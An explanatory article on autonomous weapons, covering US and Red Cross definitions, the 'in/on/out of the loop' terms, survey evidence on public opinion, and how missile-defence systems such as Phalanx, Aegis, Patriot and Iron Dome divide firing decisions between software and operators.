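# Autonomous drones and missile defences: how they decide to fire, and what happens when people have less control

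## What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Some of the guns and missiles that protect ships and bases against incoming missiles are autonomous, as are some drones that search an area and dive on what they find. Most military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot flies them by radio and chooses what they hit.

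Autonomy in this sense is older than artificial intelligence (AI). A sea mine explodes when a hull comes close enough to set off its fuse, without anyone choosing the ship. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s. Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. AI has widened the range of things a weapon can look for. A mine or a radar-seeking drone responds to one simple signal, whereas image-recognition software can search camera pictures for a tank.

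Governments, armies and campaigners often use the word "autonomous" to mean different things, so it helps to look at what the machine does and what a person does at each step of an attack.

### From detection to attack

An engagement is an attack by a weapon on a particular target. The steps before, during and after the attack form the engagement sequence: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess the result. A warship might go through this sequence when an anti-ship missile is flying towards it just above the waves.

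The ship's radar sends out pulses and picks up an echo. One echo could come from a wave or a flock of birds, so a computer joins the echoes from successive sweeps into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and heading. Both steps are automatic, but identification can also involve people. Software compares the track with a target profile, a stored description (shape, heat, radar signal, speed) that a weapon checks against what its sensors detect. The ship may also send a radio query that a friendly aircraft would answer. An officer can add information the sensors lack, such as an airline's timetable, a warning from another ship, or word that allied jets are due back from a patrol.

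The next step is to decide whether to attack, with which weapon and when. A person can make the whole decision, keep only a veto, or settle it in advance by writing rules, such as to fire at anything above a certain speed that approaches the ship from a certain direction. Machines then launch the interceptor and steer it onto the fast-moving target. Afterwards the radar shows whether the track has vanished, and if it hasn't, either the software or an officer can order a second shot.

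A fast missile leaves a ship's crew little time to decide whether to fire. Suppose the missile flies at about 300 metres per second and comes over the horizon 27 kilometres away, so that it will arrive in 90 seconds. If the radar and its software take 20 seconds to track and identify it, and an interceptor takes 30 to reach it, the officer in charge has at most 40 seconds to decide, and fewer if the ship is to have time for a second shot. If several missiles came at once, the officer would have to make several such decisions in the same 40 seconds.

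Designers can divide the decision to fire between software and an officer in several ways. The software can propose a target and hold fire until an officer approves. It can fire on its own when a track meets the rules, while an officer watches a screen and can cancel. Or it can fire without any involvement from an officer once the system is on. The radar, computer and interceptor may be identical in every case, and one system can offer several of these arrangements as modes. Even when no officer is involved at the moment of firing, people have already written the rules and chosen when and where to turn the system on.

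### The American categories and the Red Cross definition

Definitions from the United States have found their way into much of the public debate. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), its Directive 3000.09, distinguishes these:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.
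- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous because they can fire without approval, even though an operator can override them. The ship's defences are in this category when the officer can only watch and cancel. The department exempts supervised defences of crewed ships and bases from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons.

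The semi-autonomous category covers more automation than its name suggests. Such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). It remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. The department defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Under this definition, an operator who picks from a list drawn up by software has still selected the target, however briefly they looked at it.

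The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, puts more weight on what the user of the weapon knows. Its position paper (ICRC, 2022) describes autonomous weapon systems as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person launches or activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike when it matches a generalised target profile. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the user therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", nor the precise time or place of the strike.

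The American and Red Cross definitions cover mostly the same weapons. Both count a ship's defences in supervised mode as autonomous, because the sensors trigger the shot even though an officer can cancel it. The definitions differ on mines. Mines fit the Red Cross definition because they have a crude sensor and a crude target profile, and no person chooses the victim, but the U.S. Department of Defense excludes them from its directive.

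### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists, scholars and officers more often speak of a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until they approve, on the loop if they can only stop an attack, and out of the loop if they have no part in the attack once the weapon is active. Just Security matches the first two terms to the American categories but says the match is rough.

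| The person's part after activation | Loop term | Nearest US category | Autonomous in the ICRC's wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the target or approves each attack | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No, if the person picks the individual target |
| Watches and can stop an attack | On the loop | Operator-supervised, a kind of autonomous weapon | Yes |
| None | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes |

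A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot who fires it chooses the target aircraft. But the pilot cannot call the missile back, and for the last part of its flight nobody can approve or stop the attack.

The two vocabularies also have separate origins. Before the directive was revised in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The glossary of the 2023 text has no entry for it either. The phrase has since appeared in American targeting doctrine, with a different meaning. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems "in which a human initiates actions",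 and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. Initiating an action is a looser requirement than approving each attack, because a soldier who launches a drone in the morning has initiated whatever it does at noon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The second claim is more informative, because the first does not specify which decisions are critical.

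None of these terms specifies how much human control is enough. The U.S. Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the U.S. phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment.

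### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

The Altius, a family of tube-launched drones from the American company Anduril, is a good test of these categories. Its armed versions are loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they hit a target. When Anduril introduced them in October 2022, it claimed that the Altius had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike, target recognition and collaborative teaming", according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. Users can program the drone before take-off to search for, find and strike a target with no remote pilot, according to NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), and the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, said this on-board autonomy sets it apart.

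On that description, the Altius can run the engagement sequence from search to strike. But Anduril told TWZ, for *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), that in actual use a human operator "maintains custody of key decisions", including the order to strike once the system has identified a target. Software on the drone then flies the last stretch. A demonstration in 2023 followed this division of labour. One soldier controlled two drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead, which searched for signals of interest. When they found a surface-to-air missile site, the soldier marked it as hostile and authorised a strike, and the software reassigned the sensor drone to inspect the damage. The soldier helped identify the target and made the decision to strike, and machines did most of the rest.

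Anduril's descriptions of its Altius drone vary. It has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised weapon. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack or abort, which would make it semi-autonomous in use.

The evidence for both the capacity and the restraint comes largely from a company that sells drones. People who work closely with Ukraine's military told NPR that many new weapons, from a range of makers, had not yet performed as advertised. The example is still relevant because an American soldier operated an Altius-700M in a 2026 exercise, and the US Army envisages the armed version as a weapon for its divisions, as Roaten (2026) reported in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*.

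The American definitions do not settle which category the Altius belongs to, because they define autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users *intend* them to do. A drone that can select its own targets, but that its users reserve for targets an operator has selected, fits the wording of both definitions. Just Security resolves the overlap by calling a weapon fully autonomous if it is both able and authorised to select and attack targets on its own. This works well for describing a particular attack, but it also means that a commander's new order can change a weapon's category overnight, with no change that an outsider could see. It therefore matters a great deal whether the restraint is built into the weapon or set by procedure, because software that blocks the dive until a command arrives is a firmer barrier than an instruction in a manual. Just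 Security attributes the restraint on the Altius to system design and operating procedure together.

### The formation that scatters

A weapon can be hard to classify even when intentions are clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" as well as a single target. The U.S. Department of Defense uses this term for a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and not for a general class of targets. An operator may therefore select "the eight tanks by the bridge" but not "any tank of that model".

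In a case posed by Just Security, aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. May the drones search for them one by one?

Suppose a person approves an attack on eight tanks standing together by a bridge, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones take off 20 minutes later. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in that time, so the eight could be anywhere in a circle of some 300 square kilometres, perhaps among tanks of other units that nobody approved as targets. The circle grows while the drones fly. The drones' sensors can still match a target profile, such as the shape or heat of a tank, but other tanks fit the same profile, so a drone that finds one can't tell whether it was by the bridge. Continuous surveillance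 would solve this problem by tracking each tank from the moment of approval.

Even without such a track, the commander has arguably still chosen the targets. The commander picked those tanks, tanks scatter when they expect an attack, and a short search of a limited area will mostly find the ones the commander meant. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts similar reasoning for "fire and forget" missiles, which it classes as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The argument is weaker for the drones because they would search hundreds of square kilometres, while a seeker that switches on close to its target covers a small patch of ground or sky. The department sets no minimum probability for a target to count as selected. Just Security concludes that the search would arguably break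 the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be held responsible for a resulting unlawful attack. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that a presidential memo of June 2026 requires an updated directive, in which the Pentagon could settle the question.

Under the existing text, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended must break it off or get further input from the operator. If the commander approved a strike at the bridge, the drones should turn away or send back pictures and wait. If the commander approved an hour's search of 300 square kilometres around it, the drones could stay within that limit and still hit tanks the commander never saw. In the ICRC's wording, that second attack is autonomous regardless of what the Pentagon calls it, because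 the person who launched the drones did not know which tanks they would strike, or exactly where or when.

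## What the public fears and what surveys show

People object to autonomous weapons for different reasons. Some think a machine should never choose whom to kill, while others would accept that if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Officials, campaigners and researchers repeatedly make five claims, and testing each one requires different evidence.

### Five claims

The claim that machines will choose human targets by themselves has the most prominent backers. On 25 August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). They asked states to start negotiating a binding treaty at once. In October 2023 they had asked states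 to finish one by 2026 (UN News, 2023).

The UN and the ICRC draw their red line at autonomous weapons that target people. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles does not cross it, even though the ICRC counts such a gun as autonomous. The 2026 appeal does not call for a blanket ban, and neither organisation has confirmed that armies are using the weapons it describes, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Analysts say that Russia has used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and the United States has used them in Iran, AFP reported in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). Only investigations of particular strikes can establish whether a machine chose the people it hit.

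People also fear that the weapons will mistake civilians for fighters. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a technical reason for this fear in 2026 when he said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Frontier systems are the most advanced general-purpose AI, a different technology from the radar software that guides an interceptor. Each kind of system has to be tested to find its error rate.

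Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations worries about weapons that do wait for a person's approval. She asked AFP what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement instead of "simply providing a rubber stamp" for the machine's recommendations. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the UN talks are too narrow because they leave out the AI that armies use to generate targets. He said American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have shared the work of approving the targets.

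Many campaigners and legal scholars fear that nobody will be held responsible for a wrongful death, a problem they call a responsibility gap. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, links the problem to AI systems that people find increasingly hard to understand. Court cases and military inquiries would show whether commanders do escape blame.

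Scholars have also argued that automatic reactions could widen a war. If weapons respond faster than officers can follow, a mistaken shot could draw return fire before anyone intervenes. *Algorithmic Aversion*, an article about American attitudes to autonomous weapons, lists unintended escalation among the main objections to them. Unlike the other four claims, which are about a single attack, this one depends on how two armed forces react to each other.

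### What the polls have found

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed Americans in 2013 to test campaigners' claims that the public was revolted by autonomous weapons. About 55% opposed the weapons. Most of the military personnel she surveyed also opposed them, and people who were unsure tended to favour caution, she recalled in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Opposition was stronger among educated people and those who followed the news, according to *Survey widespread opposition killer robots* (2013), so ignorance is unlikely to explain it.

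The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, later paid the polling company Ipsos to survey public opinion on autonomous weapons. In December 2018, 61% of respondents across 26 countries were opposed. In December 2020, 62% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure across 28 countries (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong*, 2021). In the 2018 survey, 78% of Turks and 72% of Germans were opposed, but only 48% of Japanese (Ipsos, 2019).

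Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition Killer Robots* (2019) gives the wording of the 2018 question. Ipsos first told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. It then described weapons that, unlike current drones, would select and attack targets "without human intervention". The introduction raised the moral issue before people answered. It didn't mention soldiers the weapons might protect, or say whether the targets would be people, tanks or missiles. Among opponents in the 2020 poll, 66% thought that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line, and 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable.

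More recent polls suggest weaker opposition, at least in Germany. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) included a chart comparing views of AI and human control of weapons in Germany, France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The data probably come from a poll that the British company Public First ran for Politico in the same five countries on 6–9 February 2026. *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026) reports a British sample of 2,042 adults, surveyed online and weighted to match the population. The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives a total of 10,300 people.

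In Germany, 33% of respondents would let AI make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield even if the systems were less transparent, while 47% wanted people to decide, compared with 57% in Britain. Reports conflict on how many people favoured AI outside Germany. Kommersant gives 26%, but Torre News' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026) says no other country exceeded 22%.

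In the 2018 Ipsos poll, only 14% of Germans supported autonomous weapons. Some of the rise since then may be real, given that Russia invaded Ukraine between the two polls. But Ipsos asked whether people supported a type of weapon, while Public First asked them to weigh human decisions against machine ones, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

### Which uses of AI people accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most detailed of the 2026 surveys. In January, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The mildest were analysing satellite images to find supply routes and recommending safe evacuation routes. The most extreme was an AI-controlled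 defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

That last use was the least popular in every country, but the average answer was lukewarm rather than hostile. Only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89, did it fall below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which does not fit a scale from 1 to 7 or its own remark that the British score is below the middle.)

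People were more comfortable with AI that identifies potential targets for air strikes or suggests attacks during combat. These are the uses where critics worry that officers will simply rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. The questions left out how long an officer would have to check a suggestion and how often officers reject one, so respondents may have approved of human supervision believing it would be thorough.

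None of these polls includes a separate question about missile defence. Jungherr and colleagues come closest, because their least popular item describes a defensive system. But that system destroys "enemy units", which most people would take to include soldiers, and an incoming missile has nobody on board. Someone who rejects the item could still want a warship to shoot down missiles automatically. The polls therefore can't show whether the public objects to the supervised defences that ships and bases already use.

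### When the scenario changes

In survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans were more willing to use autonomous weapons when they read that doing so would protect American troops. They were also more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so (Horowitz 2016, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*).

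Later polling by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation, found a similar pattern. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) reports that more Americans opposed than supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but that opinion changed when the question supposed that another country was working on them. Officials also point to rivals. Semafor reported that a British official, defending a possible end to the rule that people must always choose targets, said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

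Carpenter objected to using Horowitz's study to measure the public conscience. The phrase has legal weight because the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of those dictates. If conscience means a view of what is right, an answer that changes when one's own soldiers benefit may reflect self-interest. But armies use weapons in particular circumstances, and a poll that leaves out those circumstances may be a poor guide to what people would accept in a war. In his reply, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz called Carpenter's survey the starting point for his own.

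*Algorithmic Aversion* tested the fear of mistakes directly. In June 2022 the researchers gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, in Nigeria. A commander has to strike a suspected training camp in a village, using either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose software does. When given no information about the risk to civilians, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

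Other groups read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make the mistake, the odds rose another tenfold. Starting from 7%, support would rise to roughly 13% and then 60%, though this simple calculation ignores the researchers' adjustments for age, income and other traits. A much bigger safety advantage for the autonomous drone added little more support, so a large minority still wanted a pilot.

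The researchers also asked a separate group of 300 Americans to guess the risks. On average they put the chance of a mistake at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the pilot, which suggests that fear of error is only part of the objection.

Accountability affected support for autonomous drones less than the Ipsos answers might suggest. Respondents who read that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful killings were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to support using it.

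### What the wording does

In four surveys, Americans look anywhere from firmly opposed to almost evenly divided, depending on the question. The March 2026 figures come from the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults that Morning Consult ran for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

| What Americans judged | In favour | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
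| Developing AI-enabled weapons, 2025 | 39% | 48% | Axios |
| Letting AI weapons ever decide alone to kill in war, March 2026 | 29% | 57% | ARI |
| Using lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 | 24% | 52% | Ipsos |
| Choosing an autonomous drone over a piloted one for a strike, 2022 | 7% | 93% | *Algorithmic Aversion* |

Support is highest for "AI-enabled weapons", perhaps because this broad term can include weapons that a person aims and fires. It is lowest when respondents choose between two drones, which may be because they can approve the strike and still choose the one with a human pilot.

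In the same March 2026 poll, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. Since 29% accepted that AI weapons might sometimes decide alone, at least 4% must have agreed with both. The two answers can be consistent, because a person can want human judgment in general and still allow an exception, and the word "ever" encourages people to think of one.

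The phrase "killer robots" probably makes the weapons sound worse, and *Algorithmic Aversion* suggests that popular culture feeds distrust of them. But Ipsos used the drier "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in its 2018 question and still found 61% opposed, so the nickname cannot explain most of the opposition. The nickname often appears afterwards in headlines, such as Torre News's "killer bots". To measure its effect, a pollster would have to use the nickname with half the respondents and a neutral term with the other half, keeping everything else the same.

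*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, reports Horowitz's finding that people were more likely to support deploying autonomous weapons when a question focused on costs and benefits rather than morality. This was true even when they read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

### What polls can tell a government

Polls can show a government which uses of AI are likely to meet resistance. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system, but had almost no connection with people's views of military AI overall. Whether people thought AI was good for society was a much stronger predictor. Opinion could therefore shift with people's experience of AI at work or at home, even if the weapons stayed the same.

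National averages also hide a lot of disagreement within each country. Differences between the nine countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many people have closer experience of drones and missile attacks.

Timing can also affect survey answers. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,976 Americans taken on a single day in February, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military uses of Anthropic's AI. The answers may partly reflect which side people took in that dispute.

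Governments do not always follow majority opinion. Russia, South Korea and the United States said in November 2018 that they would not support negotiations for a new treaty on autonomous weapons. A month later, Ipsos found that 59% of Russians, 74% of South Koreans and 52% of Americans opposed these weapons, according to Amnesty International USA.

Polls also cannot show whether the fears are accurate. The Americans who put the risk of a mistaken strike at 55% were guessing, and those who switched to the autonomous drone did so after reading invented figures. A government that wanted to rely on their support would first need real error rates for the weapon in the places where it planned to use it.

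## How missile-defence systems decide to fire

Armies and navies automate missile defence mainly because an attack can leave a crew less than a minute to act. Radar pulses travel in almost straight lines while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile skimming the sea stays below a ship's horizon until it is close. The distance at which the radar can first detect it depends on two heights, both in metres:

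distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

The square roots come from the geometry of a sphere. The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends the pulses slightly downwards and carries them past the visible horizon. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that in 92 seconds, and one at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 28 seconds.

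| Height of the radar | Distance at which a missile at 5 m comes into view | Warning at 300 m/s | Warning at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 28 km | 92 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 40 m | 35 km | 118 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 3,000 m (an aircraft) | 235 km | 13 minutes | 4 minutes |

A taller mast only slightly increases the distance at which a ship's radar can detect a missile. Radar on an aircraft can reach much farther, provided that an aircraft is in the air and its radar can pick out a small missile against the waves at that distance.

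In the earlier example of a ship under attack, tracking and identification took 20 seconds and the interceptor's flight took 30. The faster missile would hit the ship before those 50 seconds had passed, even if the officer decided instantly. To stop it, the ship would have to identify it sooner and intercept it at closer range.

Ballistic missiles arc high above the ground, so they come into view earlier, but their whole flight can be short. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four minutes for its Al Samoud. When rockets are fired from Gaza, Israelis have between 15 and 90 seconds to reach shelter once the sirens start, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*.

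The U.S. military began to automate air defence after Japanese kamikaze pilots attacked its ships off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers sped up the work, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). The SAGE system of the late 1950s combined reports from radars around the edges of the United States into aircraft tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft. The operators then ordered the attack. Modern systems have kept much of this design, but many can also order the attack without an operator.

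### Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that American and other warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It has its own sensors. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure, lists a search radar that picks out moving objects, a second radar that tracks a single target, and an infrared camera. The tracking radar uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the target is approaching.

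A computer evaluates each track to decide whether it is a threat. In automatic mode, it then aims, fires, and uses the sensors to judge whether it has destroyed the target. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists the same functions. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), also written for the Navy, explains that the designers wanted the system to respond faster than a person could.

In manual mode, the computer still finds and evaluates the target and recommends firing, but an operator pulls the trigger. An operator who knows only what the gun's own sensors show has little basis for disagreeing with the recommendation. An operator at the gun's other control panel, in the ship's combat information centre, has more information because the crew there combines reports from other radars and the radio.

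The operator can override the gun in automatic mode too, but has to be quick. At its higher rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, Phalanx would empty its 1,550-round magazine in 21 seconds. An operator who took two seconds to notice a mistake and react would stop the gun after it had fired 150 rounds.

Few other things look like a missile coming in low and fast over the sea. But General Dynamics also advertises Phalanx for use against helicopters, small aircraft and fast boats. The argument for automatic fire is much weaker for these targets, because they are easier to confuse with civilian traffic and their lower speed gives the crew more time to check.

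Phalanx protects one ship at short range. Aegis, the main combat system on many American warships, links a ship's long-range radar to its missiles and other weapons. The radar searches for targets, tracks them and guides interceptors at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). It sends its data to a command-and-decision computer at the centre of the system.

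The crew controls that computer largely through doctrine statements, which set an automatic action for any target that meets certain conditions, such as a height and a speed. The crew can tailor the statements to the situation. In the open ocean during a war, broad conditions might endanger nobody else, but in a strait under an airline route, a descending airliner could meet the same conditions. If the conditions are too narrow, a missile that flies a little higher or slower than expected will not trigger the automatic action.

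Whoever writes a doctrine statement is making decisions about targets that nobody has detected yet, and needs to know exactly how the system will apply the statement. The U.S. Navy's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which covers manuals for ships' combat systems in general, requires one volume to help crews develop their ship's doctrine. That volume must describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation.

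### Patriot

Patriot is the U.S. Army's mobile defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. A single radar detects and tracks objects, helps to classify and identify them, and guides the interceptors. An aircraft that does not answer the crew's radio query may still be friendly, because its transponder could be broken or wrongly set. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's slides, the crew can then look up the aircraft's flight history or ask other sources, such as a radar aircraft.

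According to the U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software then classifies which tracks are hostile and threatening and sets the order in which to attack them. It shows the results to the operators and, depending on the mode, either carries out the attacks or waits for a command.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. According to his *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. If the operator is distracted or can't make sense of the screen and so does nothing, Patriot will therefore hold fire in semi-automatic mode but shoot in automatic mode. In both modes the operator can abort the interceptor in flight, which gives them a few more seconds to reconsider.

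According to another U.S. Army manual, Patriot has a separate setting for identification, which can be automatic or manual. If operators identify tracks by hand while the system engages automatically, labelling a track hostile could amount to an order to fire.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, in skies that it may share with allied jets and airliners. Hawley and his colleagues concluded that the automatic mode's rules were too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded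 Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles changed that during the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because the steps of such an engagement are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each one. Hawley accepts this, but he argues that automatic mode gave operators too few chances to influence an engagement and that the Army came to trust it too much. He had warned the Army about this in 1992 and had a reputation to defend, but he also knew the system unusually well, and the Army's manuals confirm how the modes work.

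During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders improvised a safeguard by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". But if a track was already on the screen, the order "bring your launchers to ready" had the same effect as an order to fire. One officer gave that order meaning only to prepare, and the misunderstanding contributed to one of the war's friendly-fire deaths.

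The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for every shot. For ballistic missiles there was often too little time to get approval, and Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

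### Iron Dome

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, first works out which rockets to ignore. Its radar tracks each rocket long enough to calculate where it will land. If that is open ground, the battery can save its interceptors. Its launchers hold 60 to 80, according to figures in CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. Ignoring a rocket can also put lives at risk, because if the calculation is wrong, the rocket can hit a house without any soldier having had the chance to approve an interception.

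For each rocket that threatens a protected area, the software compares more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. It matches interceptors, launchers and interception points, and accounts for no-fire zones and friendly aircraft. It then proposes the best plan to the operator, and firing starts as soon as the operator approves it. The operator can also choose another of the suggested plans, or override the software and pick a launcher.

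The soldiers have very little time to do this. Ynetnews describes crews of Iron Dome, Patriot and Arrow (another Israeli missile defence) approving launches with "only seconds to decide", and Israel Today calls the Iron Dome decision a split-second one. Nobody can check 800 interceptions in that time, but a soldier can check whether the overall picture makes sense, for example whether rockets are really coming from that direction or whether an Israeli aircraft has just entered the area.

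That may be enough for most rockets. A rocket has nobody on board, so an unnecessary interception usually just wastes an interceptor and drops some debris. Firing at an aircraft would be a more serious mistake, and a soldier with outside information can help most in preventing it.

### When many missiles come at once

Suppose the officer on the ship has 40 seconds for decisions and needs eight seconds to look at a track and approve a shot, which allows five approvals. If ten missiles come over the horizon together, the officer has no time for five of them. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each shot needs its own approval, the officer can approve both shots at two missiles and only one at a third.

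More officers would help, but they have to agree on who takes which incoming missile, or two of them may fire at the same one and leave another untargeted. The number of launches to approve also grows faster than the number of officers. A Patriot battalion can have up to 192 interceptors ready to fire. One officer approving them all at five seconds each would take 16 minutes, more than twice the flight time of an Al Hussein.

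A crew also can't make up for slow approvals by approving each shot faster. An officer who spends one second on each track confirms that the software has proposed a shot but learns almost nothing about the target.

A commander who expects a large attack can instead approve many shots at once. One way is to approve a whole firing plan, in which the software has assigned an interceptor to every track. This takes about as long for 20 missiles as for two, but if one of the 20 tracks is a friendly aircraft, the approval includes firing at it. The commander can also switch the system to automatic mode for the length of the attack, with rules about which tracks to fire at. No one then approves individual shots, and the operator watches for any that look wrong.

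People often make the decision to fire when they set up and activate these systems. They write the rules, select the mode, mark out the areas where the system may not fire, decide who can hold fire, and turn the system on. They may make these choices minutes before the shot or much earlier. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* (2026) describes military space systems in which software acts within milliseconds on rules that people wrote months in advance.

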